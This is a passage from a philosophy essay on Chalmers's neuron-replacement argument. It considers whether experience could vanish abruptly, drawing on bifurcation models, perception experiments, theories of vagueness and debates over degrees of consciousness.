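But if a unit is a hundredth of a second, half a million units is about 80 minutes. The swap that crosses the fold would take at least that long to end Dave's experience, and his vividness would stay close to 0.71 for most of that time. Change is very slow just past a fold because the drain is barely stronger than the reinforcement. *Pitchfork Bifurcations*, another set of course notes, describes a similar delay, called critical slowing down, near a related kind of bifurcation. The delay would be shorter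 if the surgeons kept going. A billion swaps past the fold, at L = −0.26, vividness would fall from 0.71 to 0.05 in under 30 units, or less than a third of a second. Random fluctuations in the brain could also shorten the delay. Even so, Sebastián and Martínez's description of the system as falling "off a cliff" doesn't fit the first systems past the edge, unless the basic unit of time is extremely short.

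Even a slow collapse is a sudden loss along the series, because once each system has settled, one has a vividness of 0.71 and its neighbour has none. Mogensen's observation that H falls continuously in time does show that the collapse is consistent with everything Chalmers says about known laws. Chalmers claims that magnitudes depend continuously on other magnitudes. At the fold, the stability of a certain value of H changes discontinuously, but Mogensen argues that stability is arguably not a magnitude. If the model were true, experience could vanish at one swap without any brute discontinuity in the laws, so smooth laws would not rule out sudden loss.

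The model doesn't entirely avoid the problems with fading. Just before the fold, the uniforms look nearly 30 percent less vivid to the subject than they do to Dave, though both describe them in the same words. As the subject's experience collapses, he can also at some point barely see the uniforms he is praising. Chalmers would object to both. The second error is easier to accept if it lasts a fraction of a second, since people probably misjudge their passing experiences fairly often. The first would last for as long as the surgeons left him in that condition. A defender could make the first error smaller by choosing an equation in which vividness stays almost level until the fold.

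### A loss that swapping back would not reverse

In the model, experience doesn't return at the value of L where it vanished. Once vividness is zero, putting the last neuron back returns L to −0.25 but restores no experience, because zero is stable whenever L is negative. If the surgeons kept restoring neurons until L was −0.2, vividness would still be zero. A vividness of 0.85 would also be stable at that point, but something would have to push vividness above 0.53 for it to settle there. Zero becomes unstable only when L reaches 0, and then the faintest trace of vividness grows back to 1. On the scale used here, the surgeons would have to restore every neuron they had replaced. *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, a page of lecture notes, describes the same loop. This dependence of a system's state on its history as well as on present conditions is called hysteresis.

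Chalmers objects that a switch could blink Dave's experience on and off. In this model, because of hysteresis, the switch would turn his experience off, and flipping it again would have no effect.

But the consequence may be harder to believe than the blinking. Suppose two systems have the same neurons, chips and behaviour, both at L = −0.2. If surgeons made the first by removing neurons from Dave, it has vivid experience. If they made the second by restoring neurons to Robot, it has none. We also can't use the equation to tell how vivid experience is in a system built from scratch at L = −0.2, unless we already know how vivid it is at the start. Anyone who thinks that a system's experience depends on its present physical state has to reject this result or find a physical difference between the two systems. The natural candidate is H itself, which may measure something physical, such as the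 level of some brain activity that is high in one system and absent from the other.

### What could L and H be?

Mogensen's first objection is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind. They say only that we should not assume otherwise. *Pitchfork Bifurcations* also works through dx/dt = rx − x³, which is just as smooth as their equation. If x is vividness and r is the quantity of living tissue, the stable resting value of vividness is the square root of r. Vividness is then 1 when the quantity is 1, 0.5 when it is 0.25, and 0.1 when it is 0.01, so it fades gradually to zero. Smoothness therefore doesn't settle whether vividness would fade or vanish abruptly. That depends on whether vividness reinforces itself, as in the H³ term.

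A continuous process might make experience vanish abruptly because brains are full of loops in which neurons excite one another. Activity in such a loop can sustain itself above a certain strength and die out below it. If we take L to be the number of neurons taking part and H to be the activity they sustain, something like Sebastián and Martínez's equation looks reasonable.

But this story gives no reason for L to fall when a chip replaces a neuron, because the chip receives the same signals and passes on the same excitation. If L counts everything that takes part in the loop, it includes the chips, so L is the same for Robot as for Dave and vividness stays at 1 throughout the series, as Chalmers says. If L counts only living neurons, it does fall, but the loops work as well as ever, so L no longer explains the self-reinforcement. The explanation for the fold depends on function, which the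 replacement series keeps fixed.

A defender could propose that H is some other physical process, which living neurons produce and chips do not. The process would have to sustain itself, so that it could collapse at a fold, and its collapse would have to leave every neuron's firing unchanged. If it affected firing, it would be part of the functional organization, and the chips would have to reproduce its effects. Such a process is conceivable, but it isn't clear what it could be. Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion about a more sophisticated version of the view, on which someone is conscious only when some variable has a stable value. He argues that this variable can't be vividness, because any level of vividness above zero means there is experience, whether or not that level is stable. And he cannot see what other variable could become unstable just because there was less neural matter,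 while the brain's fine-grained functional organization stayed the same.

### All-or-none perception

There is evidence that perception can change abruptly in ordinary brains. The best-known early experiment, reported in Sergent and Dehaene's *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), used the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of items often miss a second target shown shortly afterwards. Participants rated how visible the second target, a word, had been on a continuous scale. According to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the scale had 21 points, with labels only at the ends. Participants could have chosen points in the middle, but they used the scale in an all-or-none fashion. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or didn't detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene suggested that a bifurcation in brain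 activity caused this, with chance deciding which way each trial went.

This fits the global workspace theory, which Dehaene helped develop. On that theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when a network spanning much of the brain takes it up and makes it widely available. Supporters call this sudden spread of activity "ignition".

A smooth process can look abrupt if researchers only examine averages. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) handled this problem more carefully in a later experiment, *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. They asked 20 people to listen for French vowels in continuous noise, report which vowel they had heard and rate its audibility. The vowels' loudness relative to the noise varied, making them anywhere from inaudible to clearly audible. Average brain activity rose steeply around the threshold of hearing. This would happen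 if activity on each trial rose steeply but smoothly with loudness. It would also happen if activity on each trial was either high or low, and high trials became more common as the vowels got louder.

If activity depends smoothly on loudness, trials with the same vowel at the same loudness should all produce fairly similar activity. If there is a bifurcation, a vowel near the threshold should sometimes produce high activity and sometimes low, so variability should peak there. Sergent and colleagues found this peak in every listener's audibility ratings. Near the threshold, the ratings formed two clusters, one around 0 percent and one above 50 percent. In electrical recordings of the brain, the peak in variability began only about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the vowel.

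They also played the same sounds to the same people without giving them a task, so the peak couldn't come from the effort of deciding on a response. The late activity still followed the pattern of a bifurcation. The researchers occasionally interrupted listeners to ask what was on their minds, and the late activity helped predict their answers.

This is good evidence that some brain processes closely tied to conscious hearing have two separate modes. The results also slightly resemble the equation for H. In Sergent and colleagues' bifurcation model, activity in the high mode can rise gradually with the strength of the stimulus, while activity in the low mode stays flat. Similarly, vividness in the equation varies between 0.71 and 1 on the upper branch and is fixed at 0 on the lower one.

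### Evidence for graded awareness

In other experiments, people did use the middle of the scale. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists several, including studies where people judged masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes. Sergent and Dehaene themselves found intermediate ratings when they used masking instead of the attentional blink. Nieuwenhuis and Kleijn later repeated the experiment with words during the blink and also found intermediate ratings. So the 2004 result may depend on details of the method.

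Some researchers explain graded ratings while holding that awareness is all or none. According to the partial awareness hypothesis, described in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, the parts of a stimulus can become conscious separately. Someone might see a word's colour but not its letters, and so give it a middling rating even though awareness of each feature was all or none. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* presents evidence against this explanation and for the view that an experience as a whole can be weak.

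The conflicting results could also reflect real differences between situations. In *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, Kiefer and Kammer (2017) suggest that awareness may emerge abruptly or gradually depending on the context. They tested this by varying the task people performed on masked words. *Gradedness of gist perception* likewise found that awareness of scenes was more graded when people were also doing a demanding second task.

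Ratings are an imperfect measure of experience. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports five studies of people who failed to notice something in plain view because they were attending to something else. As a group, those who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance at judging the location, colour and shape of what they had missed. They also tended to be conservative, saying "no" when they may have been faintly aware of it. This tendency could make a graded experience look all-or-none.

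The same rating can describe two different situations. Someone who reports a "brief glimpse" might be faintly aware of the picture or fully aware of a faint picture. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods can't tell these apart. If that is right, neither smooth nor steplike ratings show whether awareness itself comes in degrees.

A test published in 2025 by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, also challenged the idea of ignition. Supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory helped design the test. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at clearly visible pictures for varying lengths of time. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, since experience changes at both moments. The researchers generally did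 not find the second burst. This is evidence against the claim that every change in experience involves an ignition. It is less relevant to whether perception is all or none near the threshold, because the pictures were easy to see.

### Would any of this happen in the replacement series?

Even if the evidence for abrupt transitions holds up, it concerns people who are conscious throughout and either hear a vowel or don't. A listener who misses the vowel still hears the noise, feels the chair and may be thinking about something else. A sudden loss of consciousness during neuron replacement would remove all of these experiences at once.

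General anaesthesia is closer to the case in the series, because a person can lose all experience. It also allows a test for hysteresis. If consciousness collapses at something like a fold, the dose should have to fall below the level that put a person or animal under before they wake. Researchers have found this pattern in mice and fruit flies, even after allowing for the time the drug takes to reach and leave the brain. The evidence in humans is mixed. Even if the proportion of patients who respond falls smoothly as the dose rises, each patient might lose consciousness abruptly, at a slightly different dose.

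But an anaesthetic changes brain function as well as experience, and the same is true on a smaller scale of the vowels. When the late burst of activity doesn't appear, the listener says there was no vowel. In every case where we have reason to think experience stopped abruptly, function changed abruptly too. So the evidence supports the idea that a smooth change in the brain can abruptly change function, and experience with it, which Chalmers can accept.

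The evidence would support sudden loss only if experience could change abruptly without an abrupt change in function. If Sergent and colleagues ran their experiment on each member of the series, the variability in Robot's activity would peak at the threshold, as Dave's would, whether Robot heard the vowels or had no experience at all.

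## Is the argument a sorites, and what do theories of vagueness say about its threshold?

The replacement series turns Dave into Robot in a hundred billion tiny steps. Arguments of this form are often distrusted because one of them, the sorites, starts with a heap of wheat and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers replies that his argument is of a different kind. He is right about the argument as a whole, but his objection that any threshold for experience would be arbitrary is closer to the puzzle about heaps than he allows. How strong this objection is depends partly on what we should say about heaps.

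### From a heap to Robot

Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. A short version goes like this:

1. A million grains of wheat make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So a single grain of wheat makes a heap.

We reach the conclusion by applying the second claim 999,999 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reasoning works just as well in reverse. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap.

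The version for consciousness starts from the premises that Dave is conscious and that replacing one neuron with a chip never ends a system's experience. It concludes that Robot is conscious.

Everybody agrees about both ends of the wheat series, so we know the reasoning has gone wrong even before we can say how. We can't check the neuron version this way, because whether Robot is conscious is in dispute. The neuron version is flawed because it depends on the principle that a small enough change never makes the difference, and that principle fails for heaps.

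The principle seems to fail for consciousness too. In *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, Perkins considers a fetus that is not conscious at an early stage but is conscious several months later, and divides the time between into picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. Even the fastest nerve impulse travels only about the width of an atom in a picosecond, so it is hard to believe that a fetus could go from having no experience to having some in that time. But if no picosecond ever makes the difference, the fetus never becomes conscious. Anyone who accepts that the fetus starts out unconscious and later becomes conscious must give up the principle for this series, and then has little reason to trust it for Dave and Robot.

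### Why Chalmers says his argument is different

According to Chalmers, a sorites gets its force by treating a continuum as a choice between two options, as when it ignores all the piles between clear heaps and clear non-heaps. He accepts that there might be a continuum between Dave and Robot, but he argues separately that nobody could be in the middle of it, because such a person, Joe, would be wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

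The two arguments also need different premises. The sorites assumes that no single replacement takes a system from some experience to none. Chalmers assumes only that no single replacement takes a system from *rich* experience to none. If experience fades until it is faint and then stops at a single replacement, the sorites premise is false but Chalmers's is true.

Chalmers's reasoning about experience also applies to a pile of wheat. Removing one grain never takes a pile from waist-high to nothing, so anyone who clears a waist-high pile grain by grain will have a knee-high pile at some point. If knee-high piles were impossible, nobody could clear the pile this way. This reasoning is good, and it causes no trouble because knee-high piles are possible. Likewise, if Chalmers's argument fails, it fails because people like Joe are possible, a large jump is possible, or fading and jumping are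 not the only options.

Chalmers also doesn't need to say how faded experience must be before a mistake about it becomes absurd. Someone whose experience is 99.9 percent as vivid as he thinks is making an ordinary error, and there may be no exact point at which such errors become absurd. The argument needs only one system whose mistake is clearly absurd. In a note, Chalmers grants that there are real sorites arguments close to his own, and he cites one that Tienson published in 1987.

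### From n elements to n + 1

A later remark in *The Conscious Mind* is harder to reconcile with this reply. Discussing thermostats, Chalmers finds it odd that adding one element could turn a system that can't be conscious into one that can. He adds that we can avoid asking exactly when someone becomes bald, but not where experience begins. The meaning of "bald" probably leaves some cases open, but he finds it much less plausible that it could be indeterminate whether a system is conscious.

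Chalmers says only that it would be odd for one element to make the difference between having experience and lacking it, and he allows that experience could begin at a particular point. So he doesn't assert the sorites premise that one element can *never* make the difference. With that premise, we could start with a person, remove one element at a time, and conclude that whatever remains is conscious. He treats the oddness as evidence for, but not proof of, a theory in which experience has no starting point.

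Still, Chalmers appeals to the same oddness that makes the heap puzzle work. With heaps, we can explain the oddness by saying that our language never settled on an exact number of grains. He thinks this explanation probably isn't available for consciousness, so he gives the oddness more weight there.

The remark also affects the replacement series. Mogensen discusses it alongside Chalmers's apparent willingness to accept that one neuron could make the difference between a faint, degraded experience and none. If that last step is odd, fading raises a problem unrelated to Joe's mistakes, and anyone who denies that Robot is conscious seems to face it, however gradually experience declines. Chalmers suggests a possible way around the problem: if experience is made up of simpler properties that are not themselves experiences, it might "wink in" gradually as those properties combine. He doesn't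 develop the idea, and it is hard to see how it would help unless, in some cases, the combination was neither clearly an experience nor clearly not one.

The claim that any specific point would be arbitrary also doesn't show that there is no threshold. In a lottery with a hundred billion tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but one of them wins. Similarly, each neuron in the series could be very unlikely to be the one whose replacement ends experience, even if it were certain that one of them does. So Chalmers still needs his separate claim about jumps in the laws of nature.

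### Three theories of vagueness

Philosophers who think the heap argument contains a mistake disagree about what the mistake is. Three of their theories are especially useful here because each gives a different account of what a threshold would be.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact cut-offs that we cannot know. On this view, there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and the argument fails because its second claim is false when one grain is taken from a heap of that size. Chrysippus, a philosopher of the third century BC, took this view, and its best-known modern defender is Timothy Williamson. Williamson holds that a word's cut-off depends on how speakers are disposed to use it, and that we can't find it because we can't know all those dispositions, or the rule that leads from them to an exact number.

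Williamson also offers a general explanation of why we can't know about cases near the cut-off. When our knowledge is inexact, we can know that a pile is a heap only if very slightly smaller piles are heaps too. Otherwise we could easily have been wrong, and a correct answer would be partly luck. So nobody can know that the smallest heap is a heap.

The main difficulty with epistemicism is that these cut-offs are very hard to believe in, as even its defenders admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, about the rule by which a word's use determines its cut-offs. We could apparently recognise the right rule only by checking that it gave the right cut-offs, which we can't know, so the rule seems unknowable as well.

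Supervaluationists think there is no hidden number. Our use of "heap" allows many ways of making the word exact, called sharpenings, and none is uniquely correct. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A million grains make a heap" is true. For some smaller number, "this is a heap" is neither true nor false, but "this is a heap or it isn't" is still true because it holds on every sharpening.

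The main drawback of supervaluationism is that a general claim can be true without any particular case that makes it true. Every sharpening has a last heap, so "there is a last heap" is true on all of them. But no pile is the last heap on all of them, so it is not true of any particular pile that it is the last heap. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would exist only if it were true of some particular pile that it is the last heap.

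Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. As grains disappear, the value of "this is a heap" falls gradually from 1 (complete truth) to 0 (complete falsity). Each step of the heap argument is very nearly true, which explains why we find it convincing, but the small losses of truth add up. Degree theories differ in how they calculate the value of a complex sentence. In a common version, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the value of "not p" is 1 minus the value of p, and the value of "p and q" is the lower of the values of p and q.

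These rules have strange results. In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane adapts an example by Rosanna Keefe about two men, Tek and Tim. Tek is taller, and "Tek is tall" has a value of 0.5, while "Tim is tall" has a value of 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" then has a value of 0.4. But "Tek is not tall" also has a value of 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" gets 0.4 too, though it ought to be completely false because Tek is taller.

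### Ten systems and five sharpenings

To compare the theories, we can shrink the replacement series to ten systems, as if Dave's brain had only nine neurons. X1 is Dave and X10 is Robot. Suppose that "conscious" is vague, which many philosophers deny, and that it has five acceptable sharpenings. On all five, X1 to X4 are conscious and X9 and X10 are not. The last conscious system is X4 on the first sharpening, X5 on the second, and so on up to X8 on the fifth.

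An epistemicist thinks that one of these five cut-offs is correct. If it is X6, then it is true that X6 is conscious and false that X7 is, though nobody can find this out. The premise that one replacement never ends experience is then false, because the replacement that turns X6 into X7 does end it.

A supervaluationist calls a statement true if it is true on all five sharpenings, and false if it is false on all five. "X6 is conscious" is true on the sharpenings that end at X6, X7 and X8 and false on the other two, so it is neither true nor false. "Some system is conscious and the next one isn't" is true on all five, so it is true, and the premise that one replacement never ends experience is false. But "X6 is conscious and X7 isn't" is true on only one sharpening, and the same holds for every other pair from X4 and X5 to X8 and X9. So no particular replacement can truly be said to end experience.

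We can use the same sharpenings to define a sentence's degree of truth as the share of them on which it is true. Mogensen uses a version of this idea.

| System | "This system is conscious" | "This system is conscious and the next one isn't" |
|---|---|---|
| X1 to X3 | 1 | 0 |
| X4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| X5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| X6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| X7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| X8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X9 | 0 | 0 |
| X10 | 0 | – |

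X6's value of 0.6 measures how close to the truth it is to say that X6 has any experience at all, not how strong its headache is. "If X4 is conscious, so is X5" is true on every sharpening except the one that ends at X4, so its value is 0.8. The other four conditionals, from X5 to X9, have the same value. Each of the five is mostly true, but no sharpening makes all five true.

Łukasiewicz's rules give different results for the same starting values. "X7 is conscious" and "X6 is not conscious" each have a value of 0.4, so the rules also give 0.4 to "X7 is conscious and X6 isn't". That sentence should have a value of 0, because X6 has every neuron that X7 has and one more, and no sharpening counts X7 as conscious and X6 as not. Taking the share of sharpenings on which the sentence is true gives 0.

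The rules also give different answers about whether there is a last conscious system. If a claim's degree of truth is the share of sharpenings that make it true, it is completely true that there is one, as supervaluationists say, even though for each candidate, the claim that it is the last has a value of only 0.2. On Łukasiewicz's rules, a claim that something is the case somewhere in the series is as true as its truest example. Here that is "X6 is conscious and X7 isn't", with a value of 0.6. In a very long series with tiny drops, the truest example would have a value of about 0.5.

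MacFarlane counts it as a strength of degree theories that they let us say someone with 50 million dollars is rich and someone with one dollar isn't, without accepting that there is a number of dollars at which one more makes a person rich. Classical logic doesn't allow this, so some of its rules must fail for vague words. If a sentence leads to a contradiction, a degree theorist can conclude that it isn't completely true, but not that it is completely false. Someone could then hold that Dave is conscious and Robot isn't without fully accepting that there is a last conscious system.

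This still leaves at least one exact boundary in the example. The sharpenings all agree about X4 and disagree about X5, so there is a sharp line between determinately conscious systems and borderline ones. A supervaluationist can say that it is vague which sharpenings are acceptable, and a degree theorist can say that the numbers are only a convenient model. But both then have to explain the vagueness of "borderline", and applying the original theory to "conscious" again isn't enough to do that.

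### Is a threshold for experience more arbitrary than one for a heap?

If epistemicists are right, a single hair separates being bald from not being bald, and a single grain separates heaps from everything else. The only explanation for why the cut-off was there and not one grain further on would be the untidy history of how people use the word, which would not make that number look inevitable. A threshold for experience at 25 percent silicon would look arbitrary, but so would the threshold for every vague word, so arbitrariness alone would not make consciousness a special case.

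Chalmers's point about molecules would apply to heaps as well as to consciousness. We could remove a grain of wheat a few molecules at a time until it no longer counted as a grain, so a few molecules could make the difference between a heap and a non-heap.

His other two complaints don't apply to heaps. If someone keeps removing and replacing the crucial grain, the heap goes in and out of existence, but this isn't bizarre, because the pile hardly changes, only whether the word "heap" applies to it. No law of nature has to contain a jump, either. But if Dave's experience went in and out of existence, the sight of the uniforms, the noise of the crowd and his headache would come and go with it. So Chalmers can give up the complaint about arbitrariness and still object to the size of the change.

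Someone who cannot believe epistemicism can also resist the comparison with heaps. She thinks that "heap" has no exact cut-off, so an exact cut-off for experience would still be unusual. If she is a supervaluationist, she accepts that there is a last heap, but only in the sense that every way of making our language precise would put a boundary somewhere. She can accept that there is a last conscious system in the same sense, as long as our language also leaves the boundary of experience imprecise.

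If English speakers had used the word "heap" slightly more strictly, some piles that we call heaps would not have been called heaps, though the piles themselves would have been no different. But it is hard to see how X6's headache could depend on how strictly people use the word "conscious".

An epistemicist can object to this contrast. Given what "heap" means now, whether a pile is a heap doesn't depend on usage either, since there were heaps of sand before there was any language. Usage only determines which property the word stands for, such as having at least 1,000 grains or having at least 1,001. The word "conscious" might likewise stand for one of several slightly different properties.

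This reply is correct, but the contrast between "heap" and "conscious" survives in another form. Nothing important depends on whether "heap" means having at least 1,000 grains or at least 1,001. These properties are nearly alike, and we can describe a pile completely by giving the number and arrangement of its grains. If the five sharpenings of "conscious" are like this, we can know everything about X6 and still have to choose more or less arbitrarily whether to call it conscious. Many people think this leaves something out, because we would still want to know whether X6 feels anything, such as a headache.

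Perkins describes how the supervaluationist view would work for someone who thinks that experiences are physical states. On such a view, it can be settled which brain activity a creature has but unsettled whether activity of that kind counts as an experience. For example, if experience were a matter of neurons oscillating together at a certain frequency, a brain might oscillate at a slightly lower one. There would then be no further fact about the brain to discover, and only the boundaries of the category would be open. This view is coherent, and people who accept it can treat a last conscious system much like a last heap. Chalmers can't, because he thinks that facts about experience are not just a matter of more basic facts, as facts about baldness are a matter of how many hairs someone has.

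Heaps and headaches differ even more on another version of epistemicism. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara held that the sharp boundary of a vague word shifts with the speaker's interests, and that we never find it because it is never between the two neighbouring piles we are considering. This is an appealing account of "tall" or "rich", since who counts as tall or rich does seem to depend on our purposes. But X6 can't gain or lose a headache because an observer has turned her attention to X7.

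Our uncertainty about experience also seems to be of a different kind. MacFarlane, discussing the work of Stephen Schiffer, compares being unsure how a coin will land with being torn over a borderline case. If two fair coins are tossed, we should be 0.25 confident that the first will land heads and the second tails. But if one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old, it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. MacFarlane considers this a problem for epistemicists, who have to treat both cases as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact.

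We can ask the same question about consciousness. Suppose there are three unrelated creatures, and we are half-confident about each one that it has experience. Most people would probably say we should be much less than half-confident that all three do, just as with three coins. If so, we think about experience as if there were a hidden fact about it, and the epistemicist's picture suits "conscious" better than it suits "shiny". But this is evidence only about how we think of experience. Someone persuaded that the three creatures are borderline cases might well half-believe that all three are conscious.

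Epistemicism has a problem of its own if consciousness vanishes suddenly. Suppose X6 is the last conscious system, and its experience is as rich as Dave's. If Williamson's principle about inexact knowledge applies, nobody can know that X6 is conscious, because X7 is almost exactly the same and isn't. Even X6, which has a throbbing headache, can't know it. Chalmers thinks that having an experience gives a person direct evidence of it, and most people would agree that someone with a headache knows that he is conscious. An epistemicist could answer that X6's knowledge of its own headache is not inexact, so the principle doesn't cover it. But the same processes lead X7 to say the same things, so the epistemicist would have to explain why X6's claim to know is more than luck.

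If usage doesn't determine where experience ends, epistemicists can't explain the location of its threshold as they do for heaps. Something else has to put the threshold at one neuron rather than the next. If a law of nature does this, Chalmers's complaint that the law would contain a jump applies again.

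## Is having less experience the same as being a borderline case?

Having less experience is not the same as being a borderline case, because Joe's tepid pink would definitely be an experience. Suppose Dave's headache gets a little weaker with each neuron that surgeons replace. It can weaken until it barely hurts and still definitely be a headache until the step at which it stops. People confuse having less experience with being a borderline case because both seem to give consciousness a gradual ending, so it is natural to picture Dave as only "sort of" conscious while his headache fades.

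### Dim lights and drowsy patients

Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. The light may be bright or dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, more or less attentive, and closer to waking or to dreaming, but he thinks a person who has any experience at all is conscious.

*The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, applies the same idea to a patient as an anaesthetic takes effect. She is only partly awake, and we might call her barely conscious, but it is definitely like something to be partly awake. Someone who can barely make out a shape in the mist is also definitely having a visual experience.

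The content of an experience can also be indefinite. Schwitzgebel points out that you can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles. You can have a name on the tip of your tongue and sense its first letter and rough length without recalling it. You definitely have these experiences, even though their contents are vague. Simon adds that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, though it is an experience either way. He also accepts that it can be indeterminate whether someone was conscious for most of some period, as long as there is a definite answer for each moment.

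Schwitzgebel and Simon disagree about whether borderline consciousness exists, but they agree that cases like the speckled hen are not examples of it. So the fact that experience can be faint, muddled or sketchy doesn't show that it can be borderline.

### Words that allow degrees but have a minimum

Linguists call an adjective gradable if it fits naturally with expressions like "very", "slightly" and "more than". Gradable adjectives differ in how much of a quality something needs before the word applies. Everyone has some height, but only people above a certain standard are tall, and that standard depends on whom we compare them with. In Simon's example, a man who is 5'10" is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary-sized European men, but not if the comparison includes children or many professional basketball players.

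Other gradable adjectives have a minimum standard, meaning they apply to anything that has the quality to any degree. A shirt is dirty if it has any dirt on it, though some shirts are much dirtier than others. The word "half" helps identify these adjectives. "Open" has a minimum standard because a half-open door is open, while "full" doesn't because a half-full glass isn't full.

Simon suggests that "phenomenally conscious" has a minimum standard, like "voluminous" when it means having some volume. An ocean has far more volume than a teacup, but the teacup definitely has volume, and only something like a geometric point has none. Volume therefore comes in degrees without any borderline cases of having it. Simon accepts that consciousness can be more or less intense in the same way, but he denies the view, which some degree theorists would hold, that statements about who is conscious can be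 more or less true.

The comparison shows that a quality can come in degrees without having borderline cases, but a minimum standard doesn't guarantee an exact boundary. The heating element of an electric stove glows if it gives off any visible light, so "glowing" has a minimum standard. As the element warms up, it gives off only infrared radiation at first, and later a faint deep red. But the eye's sensitivity decreases gradually towards the infrared, so no exact wavelength marks the end of visible light. At some point it may be indeterminate whether the element is giving off any visible light. A minimum-standard word is exact only if it is always determinate whether something has more than zero of the quality.

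Simon notes that the comparison with light is imperfect, because some people think indeterminacy arises at the quantum level. He needs a further argument to show that consciousness is more like volume than like glowing, and he bases it on the idea that we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves without experience.

Ordinary uses of "conscious" don't settle the matter. Berit Brogaard argues that "conscious" can work like "tall", as in "Mary is quite conscious for someone in a vegetative state", where the comparison with other patients seems to change the standard. Simon cites Miguel Ángel Sebastián's reply that "conscious" doesn't mean phenomenally conscious in this sentence. This is plausible, since a doctor who said it would probably be talking about how responsive Mary is. The test with "half" suggests something similar. If a nurse says a patient is half conscious, many of us would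 hesitate to conclude that he is conscious. But if he can see the blurred lights of the ward, he is conscious in the philosophers' sense without qualification.

### Does consciousness itself come in degrees?

Everyone in this debate agrees that pains vary in intensity, but they disagree about whether a person can be more or less conscious.

Clinicians and neuroscientists often speak of "levels of consciousness", with coma near the bottom, drowsiness higher up and normal wakefulness near the top. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) criticize this way of speaking in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* They argue that a sighted person is conscious of more things than a blind person but isn't more conscious. If being conscious means that there is something it is like to be you, it seems you either meet this condition or you don't.

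Bayne and his colleagues doubt that states of consciousness can be ordered on a single scale, and they recommend describing them along several dimensions instead of assigning each one a level. States differ in what kinds of things a person can experience, and in what the person can do with those experiences, such as reason about them or use them to guide action. Someone in a vivid dream may have richer experiences than someone under light sedation but less control over her thinking. It isn't clear what would make one of them more conscious than the other.

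Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, contends that the most prominent objections to degrees of consciousness fail. Even if a creature must either be conscious or not, some creatures could be more conscious than others. Similarly, an object either has mass or it doesn't, and yet some objects have more mass than others.

The difficulty of ranking some conscious states doesn't rule out degrees of consciousness either. Russia has a larger area than India but a smaller population, so there may be no answer to which is the bigger country. But both are bigger than Malta, which has less land and fewer people. In the same way, we might be unable to rank a dreamer against a sedated patient and still be right that a fully alert person is more conscious than someone who is just regaining consciousness.

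The example of the blind person is harder to answer, and the answer may depend on what we mean by consciousness. Lee's *The Light & the Room* finds two ways to understand the common metaphor of the "lights being on inside". Consciousness could be the light, meaning whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, or the lit room, meaning what it feels like to be that creature. If we mean the room, a sighted person has more consciousness in some sense, because her room has more in it. Bayne and his colleagues seem right if we mean the light, since the contents of the room then make no difference.

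Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, defend talk of degrees on linguistic grounds. They argue that "conscious", in the sense that concerns philosophers, sometimes works as a minimum-standard gradable adjective. They also address the objection that many comparisons sound wrong when phrased with "what it is like". It is odd, for example, to say that there is more something it is like to be a person than to be a bat. But a phrase can sound wrong because of its grammar, even if the quality it describes comes in degrees. Simon also allows that "conscious" can be a minimum-standard gradable adjective, so someone can accept Lee and Mankowitz's conclusion and still hold that there is always an exact answer about whether a creature is conscious.

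The related word "aware" also allows degrees. Silva and Siscoe (2025), in *Awareness by Degree*, show that "aware that" passes all the standard tests for gradable expressions, but "knows that" does not. We can say that one driver is more aware than another that the road is icy, but not that he knows it more. This could support degrees of consciousness if being conscious were being aware of one's own mental states. But awareness that something is the case may not be the same as experience, so the evidence is indirect.

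Lee thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that it does. Integrated information theory is a clear example, because Φ is its measure of how much consciousness a system has.

For other theories, a graded quantity in the brain doesn't by itself establish that consciousness comes in degrees. Exam marks come in degrees, but a student who scores 90 hasn't passed to a greater degree than one who scores 60. If consciousness requires that information be available to enough of the brain, perhaps availability beyond that threshold, like marks above the pass mark, doesn't make someone more conscious. This is presumably why Lee also develops an account of when a graded property counts as degrees of consciousness.

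This dispute matters less to the replacement series than one might expect. Chalmers's fading requires only that the uniforms look paler to Joe and the crowd sounds quieter. Bayne and his colleagues can accept that this is possible and say that Joe has less vivid experiences than Dave but is no less conscious. Lee can instead say that Joe is less conscious, but neither description makes Joe a borderline case.

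### A smaller quantity of the same experience

Joe could also have less experience than Dave without having a dimmer one. Nick Bostrom suggested this in *Quantity of experience* (2006), starting from the question of whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. The physical facts are clear, since two lumps of matter are going through the same process. The question is how many experiences they produce. Bostrom answers that there are two, and he thinks this matters morally. If copying a brain in severe pain didn't add to the amount of pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy.

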